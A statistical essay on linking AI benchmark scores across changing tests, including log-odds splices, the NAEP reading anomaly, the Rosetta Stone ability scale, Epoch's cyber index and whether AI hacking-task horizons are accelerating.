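| Separate lines | scores on each test | none about how the tests relate |
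| Splice | models scored on both tests | changing the test shifts every model's score by the same amount on a suitable scale |
| Anchor tasks | tasks that appear in both tests | the shared tasks are as hard as before, and models gain as much on the other tasks |
| Shared ability scale | many tests, connected by shared models | one number describes a model's ability on every test |

### Separate lines

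The safest choice is to plot each test as its own line and never convert scores from one test to another. The analyst can still see which of two models did better on each test and whether most of the lines are rising. But each line is short, and a reader can't tell whether ten points on one test represent more progress than ten points on another.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also tested it on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, where it scored 39.0%. Plotting the two versions on separate charts keeps readers from mistaking the lower score for a loss of ability.

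### A splice with two overlap models

A splice uses overlap models to convert scores from one test to the scale of another. Percentages are a poor scale for this. Suppose an overlap model scores 50% on an old test and 20% on a harder new one. Subtracting 30 points from every old score would give a model that scored 20% on the old test an impossible −10% on the new one. Log-odds avoid this problem:

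L = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0 and a score of 20% has log-odds of −1.39, so the overlap model's log-odds are 1.39 lower on the new test. The same shift would take the weaker model from −1.39 to −2.77, which is a score of about 6%.

This calculation assumes that the new test lowers every model's log-odds by the same amount. Checking this assumption requires at least two overlap models. ExploitGym is a real example, because its results have been counted under two rules. The official rule counts an attack only if it uses the vulnerability the model was given. A looser rule counts every captured flag, even if the model used a different vulnerability. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives both counts, out of 898 tasks, for two Anthropic models.

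| Model | Official rule | Looser rule | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 (1.7%) | 36 (4.0%) | 0.90 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 (17.5%) | 226 (25.2%) | 0.46 |

The two shifts differ by 0.44. If we treat the tasks as a random sample and the two models' results as independent, this difference is about twice its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The looser rule helped Opus 4.6 more because 21 of its 36 captures (58%) used a different vulnerability, compared with 69 of 226 (31%) for Mythos Preview.

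An analyst who had both counts for only one model would not have noticed the disagreement. Suppose that model were Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview had only its looser count of 226. Applying Opus 4.6's shift would convert 226 to 108 successes under the official rule, but the actual number is 157.

With both overlap models, the analyst can at least see the uncertainty. Suppose a third, hypothetical model had 100 captures under the looser rule. Applying Mythos Preview's shift would give 66 official successes, and applying Opus 4.6's would give 44. Averaging the two shifts would hide this 22-task range. It is better to publish the range, or to break the series if the range is wider than the change under study.

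The analyst could also let the shift vary with the model's strength. A straight line through the two pairs of log-odds puts the third model at 54 successes. But a line can be drawn through any two points, so the perfect fit is no evidence that the line is right. A third overlap model, preferably one whose strength lies between the other two, would test the line.

A model that took both tests can't be used to estimate the shift in log-odds between them if it scored at the floor or ceiling of either. GPT-6 Astra took both versions of ExploitBench, but it scored 100% on the original, which corresponds to infinite log-odds. Its scores therefore show that the rebuilt version is harder, but not by how much.

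### Anchor tasks

When no model has taken both tests, an analyst can link them through tasks that appear in both. Suppose an old model solved 40% of the shared tasks and a new model solved 60%, which makes the new model's log-odds 0.81 higher. If the new model scored 45% on the whole new test, the analyst can subtract 0.81 from its log-odds there and estimate that the old model would have scored about 27%.

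This method also estimates results on tasks that the old model never attempted, whereas AISI scored every model only on its 70 shared tasks. The quality of the estimate depends on the shared tasks. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, a paper on redesigning the US national school assessment, requires that they represent the content of the whole test and appear in the same context each time.

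Kolen distinguishes equating from weaker kinds of link. Equating adjusts for small differences in difficulty between tests built to the same detailed specification, so that their scores are interchangeable. Statistical methods can also link tests whose content differs substantially, but the result depends on much stronger assumptions. Most links between AI tests are of this weaker kind, because different teams wrote the tests for different purposes.

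A shared task can also become easier for reasons unrelated to general ability. Kolen describes a science question about acid rain that the assessment used between 1978 and 1988. It became easier, presumably because the news covered acid rain so much. A hacking task can become easier in the same way if someone publishes a solution and later models train on it.

### A false drop in reading scores

Linking scores can go wrong even when testers reuse old questions, as it did in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which measures what American students know and has tracked their reading since 1971. The 1986 results suggested that reading performance had fallen substantially among 9- and 17-year-olds in only two years, while 13-year-olds had improved slightly.

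NAEP's staff looked for an error and ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*). They could not rule out NAEP's changes to the assessment process, and they concluded that existing data could not show how large the effect of those changes was. Nobody had measured the same group of students under both the old and the new conditions, which would be the equivalent of testing the same AI model under both.

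Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* that a panel of experts blamed the declines on the changes in test design and administration. The majority thought these changes might have lowered the averages by hurting "poorer students" in particular. One member, the Harvard education professor Jeanne Chall, maintained that the declines were real.

NAEP tested students again in 1988 to settle the question. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) analyzed the results and attributed the apparent drop mainly to context, since the 1986 assessment had asked questions from 1984 in a different setting. *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reported that the new estimates still showed a slight decline between 1984 and 1986 at all three ages, followed by a recovery in 1988. The analysts did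 not fully understand these results, and NAEP again left the 1986 scores out of its trend report.

The new estimates turned the 13-year-olds' slight improvement into a slight decline and made the other two groups' declines much smaller. The change in conditions had therefore raised scores in one group and lowered them in the others, so no single correction would have worked for all three. The shifts for ExploitGym's two overlap models also differ, although they have the same sign.

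Zwick and colleagues summed up their advice as "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also recommended that NAEP use new questions for long-range trends only after including them in two consecutive assessments. The equivalent for AI tests would be to run new tasks alongside the old ones for two generations of models before using the new tasks to measure the trend.

NAEP then split its program in two. The main assessment could follow changes in teaching, while a separate long-term assessment kept the same booklets and procedures. AISI similarly keeps a capped hacking series fixed while its cyber ranges become harder. When METR changed its software, GPT-4o and o3 scored differently than before on the old tasks, so the fixed part must include the setup as well as the tasks.

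Congress later asked whether a single scale could link existing commercial and state tests with one another and with NAEP. The National Research Council's response, *Uncommon Measures* (1999), left policymakers and educators to decide how much imprecision to accept in such links.

### The Rosetta Stone model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put AI models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model m has an ability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

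score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is steep when the tasks are about equally hard, because a small increase in ability then takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

GPT-4o has an estimated ability of 1.77, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.09 and a slope of 4, they should score about 22%, 50% and 90%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 5, all three would score close to zero, so the test would be almost useless for comparing them.

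In log-odds, the formula becomes L = α_b × (C_m − D_b). A simple splice works when two tests have the same slope, α_b, because switching between them then shifts every model's log-odds by the same amount. Otherwise, the shift depends on the model's ability. A slope about 21% steeper under ExploitGym's official rule would exactly reproduce the two shifts in the table.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so the method relies on the fitted curve to compare models that took different tests.

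### Why benchmarks need shared models

The scores alone do not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them, and therefore the predicted scores, unchanged. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

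Suppose the data consist of two groups of benchmarks, one old and one new, and no model took tests from both. Fixing WinoGrande sets the scale for the old group only. The analyst could still move all the new models and benchmarks up by one unit, or by ten, without making any prediction worse. The data would be consistent with almost any amount of progress between the groups.

One shared model fixes the new group's position on the common scale, but not its spread. A second shared model with a different ability fixes the spread too, at least when the scores contain no error. Real scores do contain error, so a few shared models leave a lot of uncertainty, especially if their abilities are similar or their scores are near 0% or 100%.

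Fitting software may not reveal a missing connection. Ho and colleagues' procedure mildly penalizes extreme values, so it could return an answer even for two unconnected groups. The distance between the groups would then come from the penalty and the starting values instead of the data. An analyst should therefore check the connections before fitting. Ho and colleagues kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks.

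### How well the scale held up

Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models' ability had grown by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They then varied several choices:

- **Overlap.** Requiring fewer benchmarks per model gave similar abilities overall but more outliers.
- **Anchor.** Fixing the scale with a benchmark other than WinoGrande changed the estimates only slightly.
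- **Selection.** They dropped benchmarks at random 100 times. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64.
- **Curve.** A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fitted the data about as well as the S-shaped curve.

They also compared the scale with METR's time horizons, fitting the relationship on about 60% of the models and testing it on the rest. In the test models, ability on the scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. This supports using several benchmarks instead of one, although the scale and the time horizons both rise over time and would correlate to some degree anyway.

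To check for signs that developers had tuned their models to particular benchmarks, another test compared models' estimated abilities on benchmarks that developers advertise and on others. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks, less than three months of progress at the estimated rate. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of that size, so the difference may be due to chance.

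The method did worse at detecting changes in the rate of progress. In simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Ho and colleagues recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate further.

### One number for several skills

A shared scale assumes that a more able model should do better on every test, but real models have strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on software repair, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on identifying places from images. They cite a separate analysis in which two dimensions explained most of the variation in benchmark scores. The second, which the analyst called "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

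Restricting the scale to hacking reduces this problem but may not remove it. On Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra's average score was 15 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but only one point higher for evading detection. A one-dimensional model could fit both results by giving the evasion tasks a very shallow slope, meaning that hacking ability barely affects success on them. It is at least as plausible that evasion is a different skill that improved less. Two AI models are too few to decide between these explanations.

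If the benchmarks measure several skills, the choice of benchmarks determines which ones the scale mainly tracks. GPT-6 Astra would show a large gain on a scale built from ten exploitation tests and one evasion test, but a small gain if those numbers were reversed. Dropping benchmarks at random does not test for this dependence, because a random selection from a lopsided collection is usually lopsided too.

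### Changed conditions counted as ability

The formula has no term for the scaffold, token budget, number of attempts or elicitation effort. This omission does little harm if every model on a benchmark gets the same generous conditions, because the benchmark's estimated difficulty will be lower. If only the newer models get those conditions, their higher scores inflate their estimated ability.

On a benchmark with a slope of 4, a larger token budget might raise a new model's score from the 50% it would get under the old conditions to 60%. This adds 0.41 to its log-odds and, if no other benchmark is available, 0.10 to its estimated ability. At 0.55 units a year, that looks like more than two months of progress. Adding four similar benchmarks run under the old conditions would reduce the error to less than two weeks. But developers usually improve elicitation for all their tests at once, and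 averaging more of those tests would not reduce the error.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend on such conditions. Epoch AI, where three of them work, ran some of the benchmarks itself with consistent setups, but results from other sources generally used different scaffolds for different models. When a model had scores from several settings, the researchers kept the highest. They also excluded scaffolds built for a single benchmark, which removes some extreme cases.

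### Epoch AI's cyber index

In June 2026, Epoch AI used a modified version of this method to judge whether Claude Mythos Preview was a leap in hacking ability. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index. The table shows some of the inputs.

| Benchmark | Score that Epoch used | Origin of the values |
|---|---|---|
| AISI hacking tasks | pass@1 | read off plots |
| AISI cyber ranges | average share of steps completed | AISI's paper; a plot for later models |
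| CyberGym | pass@1, scaled to a ceiling of 95% | public leaderboard, with some updates |
| ExploitGym | pass@1, scaled to a ceiling of 65% | counts in the benchmark's paper |
| SCONE-bench | pass@8 | mostly a plot; a sentence for Mythos Preview |
| OpenAI capture-the-flag | pass@12 | system cards |
| OpenAI cyber ranges | pass@16 | system cards |
| CyScenarioBench | pass@1 | several developers' reports |

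Combining pass@1 with pass@16 is less of a problem here than it would be in a simple average. Each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope, so extra attempts make a benchmark look easier without favoring newer models, as long as every model on that benchmark is scored by the same rule. The index still mixes two different qualities, because pass@16 favors models that succeed rarely but on many tasks, while pass@1 favors reliable models. Epoch could not have put all the scores on one rule, because converting pass@k to pass@1 requires per-task results.

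The values read off plots probably introduce only small errors, except near 0% and 100%. Reading 97% as 98% changes the log-odds by about 0.4, ten times as much as reading 50% as 51%. The values read off plots include those for XBOW-Web, a security company's private test whose details Epoch could not confirm with the company.

How tests are divided into benchmarks can also affect the result. Ho and colleagues explain that splitting a benchmark into two similar parts doubles its weight in their method, even though the underlying data are the same. Epoch entered AISI's four difficulty levels as four benchmarks, but decided against splitting ExploitBench into its 41 separate vulnerabilities.

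### Two ceilings and a test identified by its maker

Epoch lowered CyberGym's ceiling to 95% because it found that about 5% of the task descriptions are too vague. Dividing by 0.95 raises Mythos Preview's score from 83.1% to 87.5% and Opus 4.6's from 74% to 77.9%, which widens the log-odds gap between them by 25%. Epoch suspects the true ceiling is lower still. With a 90% ceiling, the gap would be 75% wider than it is in the unscaled scores. A small correction to the ceiling can therefore widen the strongest model's apparent lead considerably.

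The 65% ceiling for ExploitGym matters less because even Mythos Preview succeeded on only 157 of the 898 tasks (about 17%), far below any plausible ceiling. Cheng and colleagues report that each model ran in its developer's recommended scaffold with a two-hour limit, so each score measures a model and its scaffold together.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all reported results on CyScenarioBench, a test made by Irregular. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro refers to a third-party benchmark, which Epoch identified as CyScenarioBench. Irregular confirmed to Epoch that the developers' numbers were comparable. The scores were 29.2% for Mythos Preview, 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0% for both Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. The two models that scored 0% rank below the others, but their scores don't measure how far below they are.

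The SCONE-bench entry is more doubtful. Epoch describes the benchmark as 405 smart contracts and took most of its scores from a plot of success rates "on all exploits". It gave Mythos Preview 100% because Anthropic wrote that the model exploited every vulnerability tested. Cheng and colleagues make that statement about an updated version with only 12 exploits, all reported after the start of 2026. If the plot covers the original 405 contracts, Epoch combined scores from two different sets of tasks under one name. A score of 12 out of 12 is also consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%.

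### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch fitted a straight line to the index since early 2025 and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. These figures use the stronger April version of Mythos Preview.

A lead in months is a ratio:

months ahead = (model's index − trend's value on that date) / trend's growth per month

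A flatter trend lengthens a model's lead because it lowers the index value expected on the model's release date and makes each index point correspond to more months. Any bias that makes earlier progress look too slow therefore exaggerates the latest model's lead. The two models' intervals overlap between three and five months but, as with METR's two doubling times, the overlap does not show whether the leads differ.

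Epoch attributes much of Mythos Preview's lead to ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-bench. ExploitBench is probably the most informative of these, because all models ran in the same scaffold with up to 300 rounds and its 16 milestones give partial credit. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities, while no other model in that scaffold did so on any. That score alone would show that Mythos Preview was ahead, but not by how much. The milestones that weaker models reached partly show how far behind they were.

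Epoch reports a sensitivity test for only one of these choices, the ExploitGym ceiling, where any value of 50% or more gives much the same result. It also confirmed the CyScenarioBench scores with Irregular. It does not report how the seven-month figure would change with a different CyberGym ceiling, without SCONE-bench, or with AISI's four difficulty levels combined. An analyst could test these choices by refitting the index without each benchmark in turn, and then without all the tests that one organization ran.

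Mythos Preview's lead probably does not depend entirely on the doubtful entries, since ExploitBench and ExploitGym show large gains on their own. The size of the lead is less certain than the published interval suggests, because the interval does not account for scores entered from the wrong set of tasks.

### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, was too hard for one generation of models and too easy for the next. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a simulated company network with no intentionally planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps.

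GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Leaving that run out is reasonable if the fault had nothing to do with the model. Counting it as a failure would lower GPT-6 Astra's score to 92%, and Sol would still rank below both newer models.

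Sol had already completed The Last Ones, AISI's earlier range, in 7 of 10 attempts, so it is an overlap model for the two ranges. But its score of 0% on Zero Energy has log-odds of minus infinity, so it can't be used to calculate a shift between the ranges. If Sol had 12 runs, its true success rate on Zero Energy could be anywhere from zero to about 22%, at 95% confidence. Zero Energy is clearly harder for Sol than The Last Ones, but these results place no upper limit on how much harder.

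The distance between the models is just as uncertain. GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could be anywhere from 78% to 100%. Again assuming 12 runs for Sol, the low end of Astra's range is 2.5 log-odds above the high end of Sol's, and the distance has no upper limit. Astra could be only slightly better than Sol if Zero Energy's slope is very steep, for instance because every attack depends on the same difficult step, or far better if the slope is shallow. Fitting the Rosetta Stone formula to these scores would not settle the question, because estimating the slope requires models that score above 0% and below 100%.

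Time and cost separate the two newer models. Constantin gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra's. With a cap of $168, about half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs would still count as successes, and fewer than half of GPT-6 Astra's would. A lower cap would not help with Sol, which failed at the full budget.

To measure the gap between Sol and the newer models, AISI needs results that fall between complete failure and complete success. It could give partial credit for progress through the network, although that is harder to define in advance when the range has no planned route. It could also use an easier range. AISI has built several ranges since April that are harder than The Last Ones, and it could link the models' scores using one on which Sol sometimes succeeds and the newer models sometimes fail.

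## Whether a steeper line means faster progress

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. It described this as an acceleration from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. A steeper line supports that conclusion only if four premises hold:

1. The test conditions stayed the same throughout the series.
2. Equal steps on the scale stand for equal amounts of progress.
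3. Nobody chose the models or the start date because of the result.
4. The change in slope is larger than its uncertainty.

If a premise fails, the line can steepen while progress keeps its old pace. It can also flatten while progress speeds up.

### Six estimates of the pace

AISI gives two figures, and Lyptus Research gives two more, which Clark quotes. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025), by the software engineer Sean Peters, gives an earlier one. AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's software tasks for comparison.

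| Estimate | Doubling time | Reliability | Budget per attempt | Start | Tasks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 50% and 80% | not stated | early 2023 | AISI's hacking suite, with lengths estimated by experts | reasoning and older models, to 2025 |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 80% | 2.5 million tokens | late 2024 | AISI's hacking suite, with over a third of tasks timed | the most capable at each date |
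| Lyptus, 2026 | 9.8 months | 50% | 2 million tokens | 2019 | 291 tasks; seven benchmarks | GPT-2 to early 2026 models |
| Lyptus, 2026 | 5.7 months | 50% | 2 million tokens | 2024 | the same | Claude 3 Opus to early 2026 models |
| Peters, mid-2025 | about 5 months | 50% | 15 or 25 tool calls on competition tasks | 2019 | 552 tasks; five benchmarks | seven, from GPT-2 to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| AISI's reading of METR's data | 4.2 months | 80% | varies by model | late 2024 | METR's software tasks | o1-preview onward, without Mythos Preview |

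Four of the six figures lie between 4.2 and 5.7 months, but part of that agreement is a coincidence. Peters's figure covers models since 2019, and over that period Lyptus found a doubling time almost twice as long. All five of Peters's benchmarks are among Lyptus's seven.

The biggest disagreement is about the oldest models. Peters found that the best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of 6 minutes. Extending a five-month doubling time back from there to November 2019, Peters's date for GPT-2, implies a horizon of a few hundredths of a second, which is shorter than any task in the suite. The Decoder reports that Lyptus's series starts with GPT-2 at 30 seconds, roughly a thousand times longer.

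The studies are not independent either. Peters writes in *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*, a page about a research grant, that the grant led to the formation of Lyptus. AISI, Lyptus and Peters all use METR's method, and the newest estimates rely on many of the same models. If developers had trained those models heavily on short, self-contained technical tasks, all the lines would have risen together.

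Data from AISI, Lyptus and METR all show horizon doubling times of about half a year or less since 2024. Their tasks, budgets and reliability levels differ, so a defect in a single suite is unlikely to explain the agreement. But whether progress has accelerated also depends on the earlier pace, and the estimates of that disagree much more.

Even the recent estimates differ more than they seem to. A doubling time of 4.2 months means about 52-fold growth in two years, while 5.7 months means about 19-fold growth.

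### What changed between AISI's two estimates

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives the basis for the 8-month figure. AISI presents it as an upper bound, so the true doubling time may have been shorter. The horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The February estimate covers the period from late 2024, when reasoning models emerged.

That change of start date could explain the whole difference. Suppose the November estimate covered the 28 months from March 2023 to July 2025. At 8 months per doubling, the horizon would have doubled 3.5 times. Suppose also that the pace changed in September 2024, after which the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. The last 10 months would account for 2.1 doublings, leaving 1.4 for the first 18 months, or one every 13 months. Both estimates would fit this history, in which the pace changed once, in September 2024,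 and did not change between November 2025 and February 2026.

An effect of this size is realistic. Moving the start date from 2019 to 2024 shortened Lyptus's estimated doubling time by a factor of 1.7, the same factor that separates AISI's two estimates.

Several other things changed or may have changed:

- **Newer models.** AISI could include models released after the November estimate. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single new model can have brought the figure down from 8. Several together might have.
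- **Checkpoints.** For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later checkpoint but plotted it at the original release date. If this doubled the first model's horizon in the 28-month example, the true number of doublings was 4.5 and the doubling time was 6.2 months.
- **Task lengths.** The November figure used expert estimates, while AISI later reported having timed people on over a third of its tasks.
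- **Reliability.** AISI's November estimate was 8 months at both 50% and 80%, so the choice of level made no difference at that point.
- **Budget and scaffold.** AISI gives a cap of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold for the February estimate, but neither detail for November's.

New task lengths alone are unlikely to explain the shorter doubling time. Suppose the old estimates compressed the scale, so that a task of true length d was given a length proportional to d^γ, with γ below 1. Every horizon would then grow at γ times its true rate, and the doubling time would appear 1/γ times as long as it really was. For a true doubling time of 4.7 months to appear as 8, γ would have to be 0.59. Experts would have had to judge one task less than four times as long as another when it was really ten times as long.

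A change of scaffold could matter more. In a separate experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one model. The improved scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that a non-optimised one needed. Switching to a scaffold improved this much, without changing the token cap, would therefore have much the same effect at that success rate as raising the cap eightfold.

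AISI does not report how much each change contributed. It could separate the effect of the start date from that of the newer data by running four fits on the February suite. Two would use the models available in November and two would use those available in February, with one fit in each pair starting in early 2023 and the other in late 2024. If the two fits starting in late 2024 gave similar doubling times, the estimated pace since then would not have changed much between November and February.

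### A false acceleration and a hidden one

Two invented series show how a change in test conditions can make progress appear to accelerate and how a test's ceiling can hide a real acceleration. In each, a developer releases four models at six-month intervals. In series A, the last model gets a larger token budget that multiplies its horizon by 3.4, as in the Lyptus rerun. In series B, every model gets the same budget, but the suite cannot measure horizons above 120 minutes.

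| Months since first release | A: true horizon | A: published | B: true horizon | B: published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| 6 | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min |
| 12 | 60 min | 60 min | 85 min | 85 min |
| 18 | 120 min | 408 min | 480 min | 120 min |
| Fitted doubling time | 6.0 months | 3.9 months | 3.6 months | 5.7 months |

Someone comparing the published figures would conclude that A progressed faster than B, when the opposite is true.

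The error in A is large because the inflated score comes at the end of the series. A standard straight-line fit to the logarithm of the horizon gives

growth rate = Σ (t − t̄) × log₂ H / Σ (t − t̄)²

where t is a model's release date, t̄ is the average date and H is the horizon. The four dates are 9 and 3 months before the average and 3 and 9 months after it, so the bottom of the fraction is 180. Multiplying the last horizon by 3.4 adds 1.77 doublings at that point and 9 × 1.77 / 180 = 0.088 doublings per month to the growth rate. The true rate is 0.167, so the fitted rate becomes 0.255, or one doubling every 3.9 months.

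Applying the same budget increase to the model released at 12 months would have had a smaller effect, giving a doubling time of 5.1 months. Applying it only to the first model would have made progress look much slower, with a doubling time of 12.8 months.

Keeping the larger budget for later models does not quickly correct the estimated trend. Suppose two more models follow, the true horizon keeps doubling every six months, and both new scores include the factor of 3.4. A fit to all six models still gives a doubling time of 4.1 months. A fit to only the last three, which share a budget, gives the correct 6 months.

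In B, the ceiling makes the fastest progress look like a slowdown. The true horizon grew from 85 to 480 minutes in the last six months, doubling every 2.4 months. The published horizon rose only from 85 to 120 minutes, which would suggest a doubling every 12 months.

Leaving out the model at the ceiling helps but does not recover the true rate. The first three models give a doubling time of 4.8 months. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of AI coding agents, follows METR's rule of excluding models with 50% horizons above 16 hours when it fits METR's data. The rule keeps unreliable measurements out of the fit but can bias the slope, because among models with true horizons near 16 hours, it excludes only those that happen to score high.

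An alternative is to treat the score at the ceiling as a lower limit. In B, the last horizon is at least 120 minutes, so the doubling time for the four models is at most 5.7 months.

A real series can contain both errors. If AISI raised its token cap only for new models, those models' scores would be inflated relative to older models' scores and even closer to the suite's ceiling.

### What an equal step means

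A bend in a line can come from the choice of scale. AISI reports that the best models completed just over 10% of its apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 and 50% in late 2025. That is a gain of about 2.2 in log-odds. Repeated gains of that size would take a model from 1.2% to 10%, then to 50%, 90% and 98.8%, which are increases of about 9, 40, 40 and 9 percentage points. On a chart of percentages, steady progress in log-odds would look like an acceleration followed by a slowdown.

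A time horizon has no upper limit of this kind, provided the suite contains long enough tasks. But a straight line on a logarithmic chart means only that task length grows by a constant factor in each equal period. If some ranges of task length are easier to advance through than others, as Nguyen and Fithian found for METR's suite, the horizon could grow quickly through an easy range and slowly afterwards even if the underlying skill improved steadily.

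"The horizon is doubling faster" is a safer claim than "models are improving faster", which also requires an argument that each doubling is equally difficult or equally important. The horizon measures the length of tasks models can complete, which matters to someone planning defences.

The reliability level can affect the slope too. If every model's success curve has the same steepness β, its 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of its 50% horizon, and both have the same doubling time. If β falls over time, the 80% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon. Suppose the 50% horizon doubles every 4 months for 16 months while β falls from 1 to 0.6. The 50% horizon grows by four doublings, but the 80% horizon grows by only 2.7, or one every 6 months. An analyst should therefore check both levels again whenever new models enter the series, even though AISI found no difference in November 2025.

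The choice of human comparison group mainly affects the height of the line. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) used results from a March 2025 hacking competition and found that AI could solve challenges that take a median participant about an hour. Peters's 6-minute horizon from the same year was based partly on the times of the fastest teams in elite competitions. If elite teams were always ten times faster than the median participant, the two methods would give different horizons but the same doubling time.

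Joining series that were measured differently would produce an implausibly steep trend. Going from Peters's 6 minutes for the best models of 2025 to Lyptus's 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026 would mean about five doublings in less than a year, or one every two months even if counted from o4-mini's release in April 2025.

### Choosing the models and the start date

The difference between Lyptus's two doubling times depends on very few models. Only three of the 15 tested models Clark lists (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) are from before 2024, and none are from 2021 or 2023. An error in the horizons of those three models would change the 9.8-month estimate, and therefore the apparent acceleration, but not the 5.7-month estimate.

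Peters's series also has no models between March 2022 and June 2024, so it can show the average pace over those 27 months but not when the pace changed.

A start date chosen for a reason outside the scores is more persuasive than one found by trying every month and keeping the steepest slope. AISI chose the emergence of reasoning models, which reflected a change in how developers trained their systems. But an analyst who has already seen the bend in the scores can usually find some development in AI to explain it, so even a sensible start date needs a check.

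One check is to calculate the doubling time from every possible start date. If the pace changed once and then stayed constant, the doubling time should fall as the start date approaches the change and then level off. In Series A as published, the doubling time is 3.9 months from the first model, 3.2 from the second and 2.2 from the last two alone. Because it keeps falling rather than leveling off, the result may depend on the final score. Without that score, the doubling time is 6 months from either of the first two start dates, so the apparent acceleration disappears.

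The same check on the true horizons in B gives 3.6, 3.0 and 2.4 months. Without the last model, the figures are 4.8 months from the first model and 4.0 from the second, so some acceleration remains.

Another check is to predict newer scores from older ones. *The Customer Is the Builder* fits METR's trend to frontier models released before what it calls the coding-agent break, then compares the prediction with later models. In series A, the first three models predict 120 minutes for the fourth, and its published score is 3.4 times higher. This gap shows that something changed, but we would need the test records to show that it was the budget.

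The rule for including models also matters. Peters included o3 in the trend because it was considered state of the art, but left out o4-mini, which scored slightly higher. AISI fits its trend to the most capable models at each date. Choosing models by reputation can miss an unexpectedly strong one, while choosing by score tends to favor models that were lucky on the test. Either rule can work if the analyst applies it to the whole series and also reports the result under the other rule.

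### How uncertain the slopes are

AISI's range of 4.1 to 5.0 months is a check on individual models, not a confidence interval. It does allow a rough estimate of one. The jackknife, a standard statistical method, estimates the standard error of a result from how much it changes when each observation is left out:

SE² = ((n − 1)/n) × Σ (Tᵢ − T̄)²

Here n is the number of models, Tᵢ is the doubling time without model i, and T̄ is the average of those doubling times. The two extremes alone imply a standard error of about 0.6 months. The 95% interval around 4.7 months is therefore at least as wide as 3.5 to 5.9 months.

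That range includes METR's 4.2 months and Lyptus's 5.7, so the recent estimates may not really differ. The 8-month estimate lies outside it. If AISI used eight models, the published extremes would limit the standard error to about 1.2 months, and 8 would still be outside the interval. This suggests that chance variation among the recent models does not explain the whole gap. However, conditions may have changed, and the comparison leaves out uncertainty from the choice of tasks and from the 8-month estimate itself.

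The tasks are a serious source of uncertainty. Only six tasks in AISI's suite take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. A different set of long tasks could raise or lower the newest models' horizons, and errors at the end of a series affect its slope most.

Peters's estimate allows a similar calculation. The straight line explains 94% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon across seven models (R² = 0.94). The ratio of the slope to its standard error is then

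√(R² × (n − 2) / (1 − R²)) = √(0.94 × 5 / 0.06) ≈ 8.9

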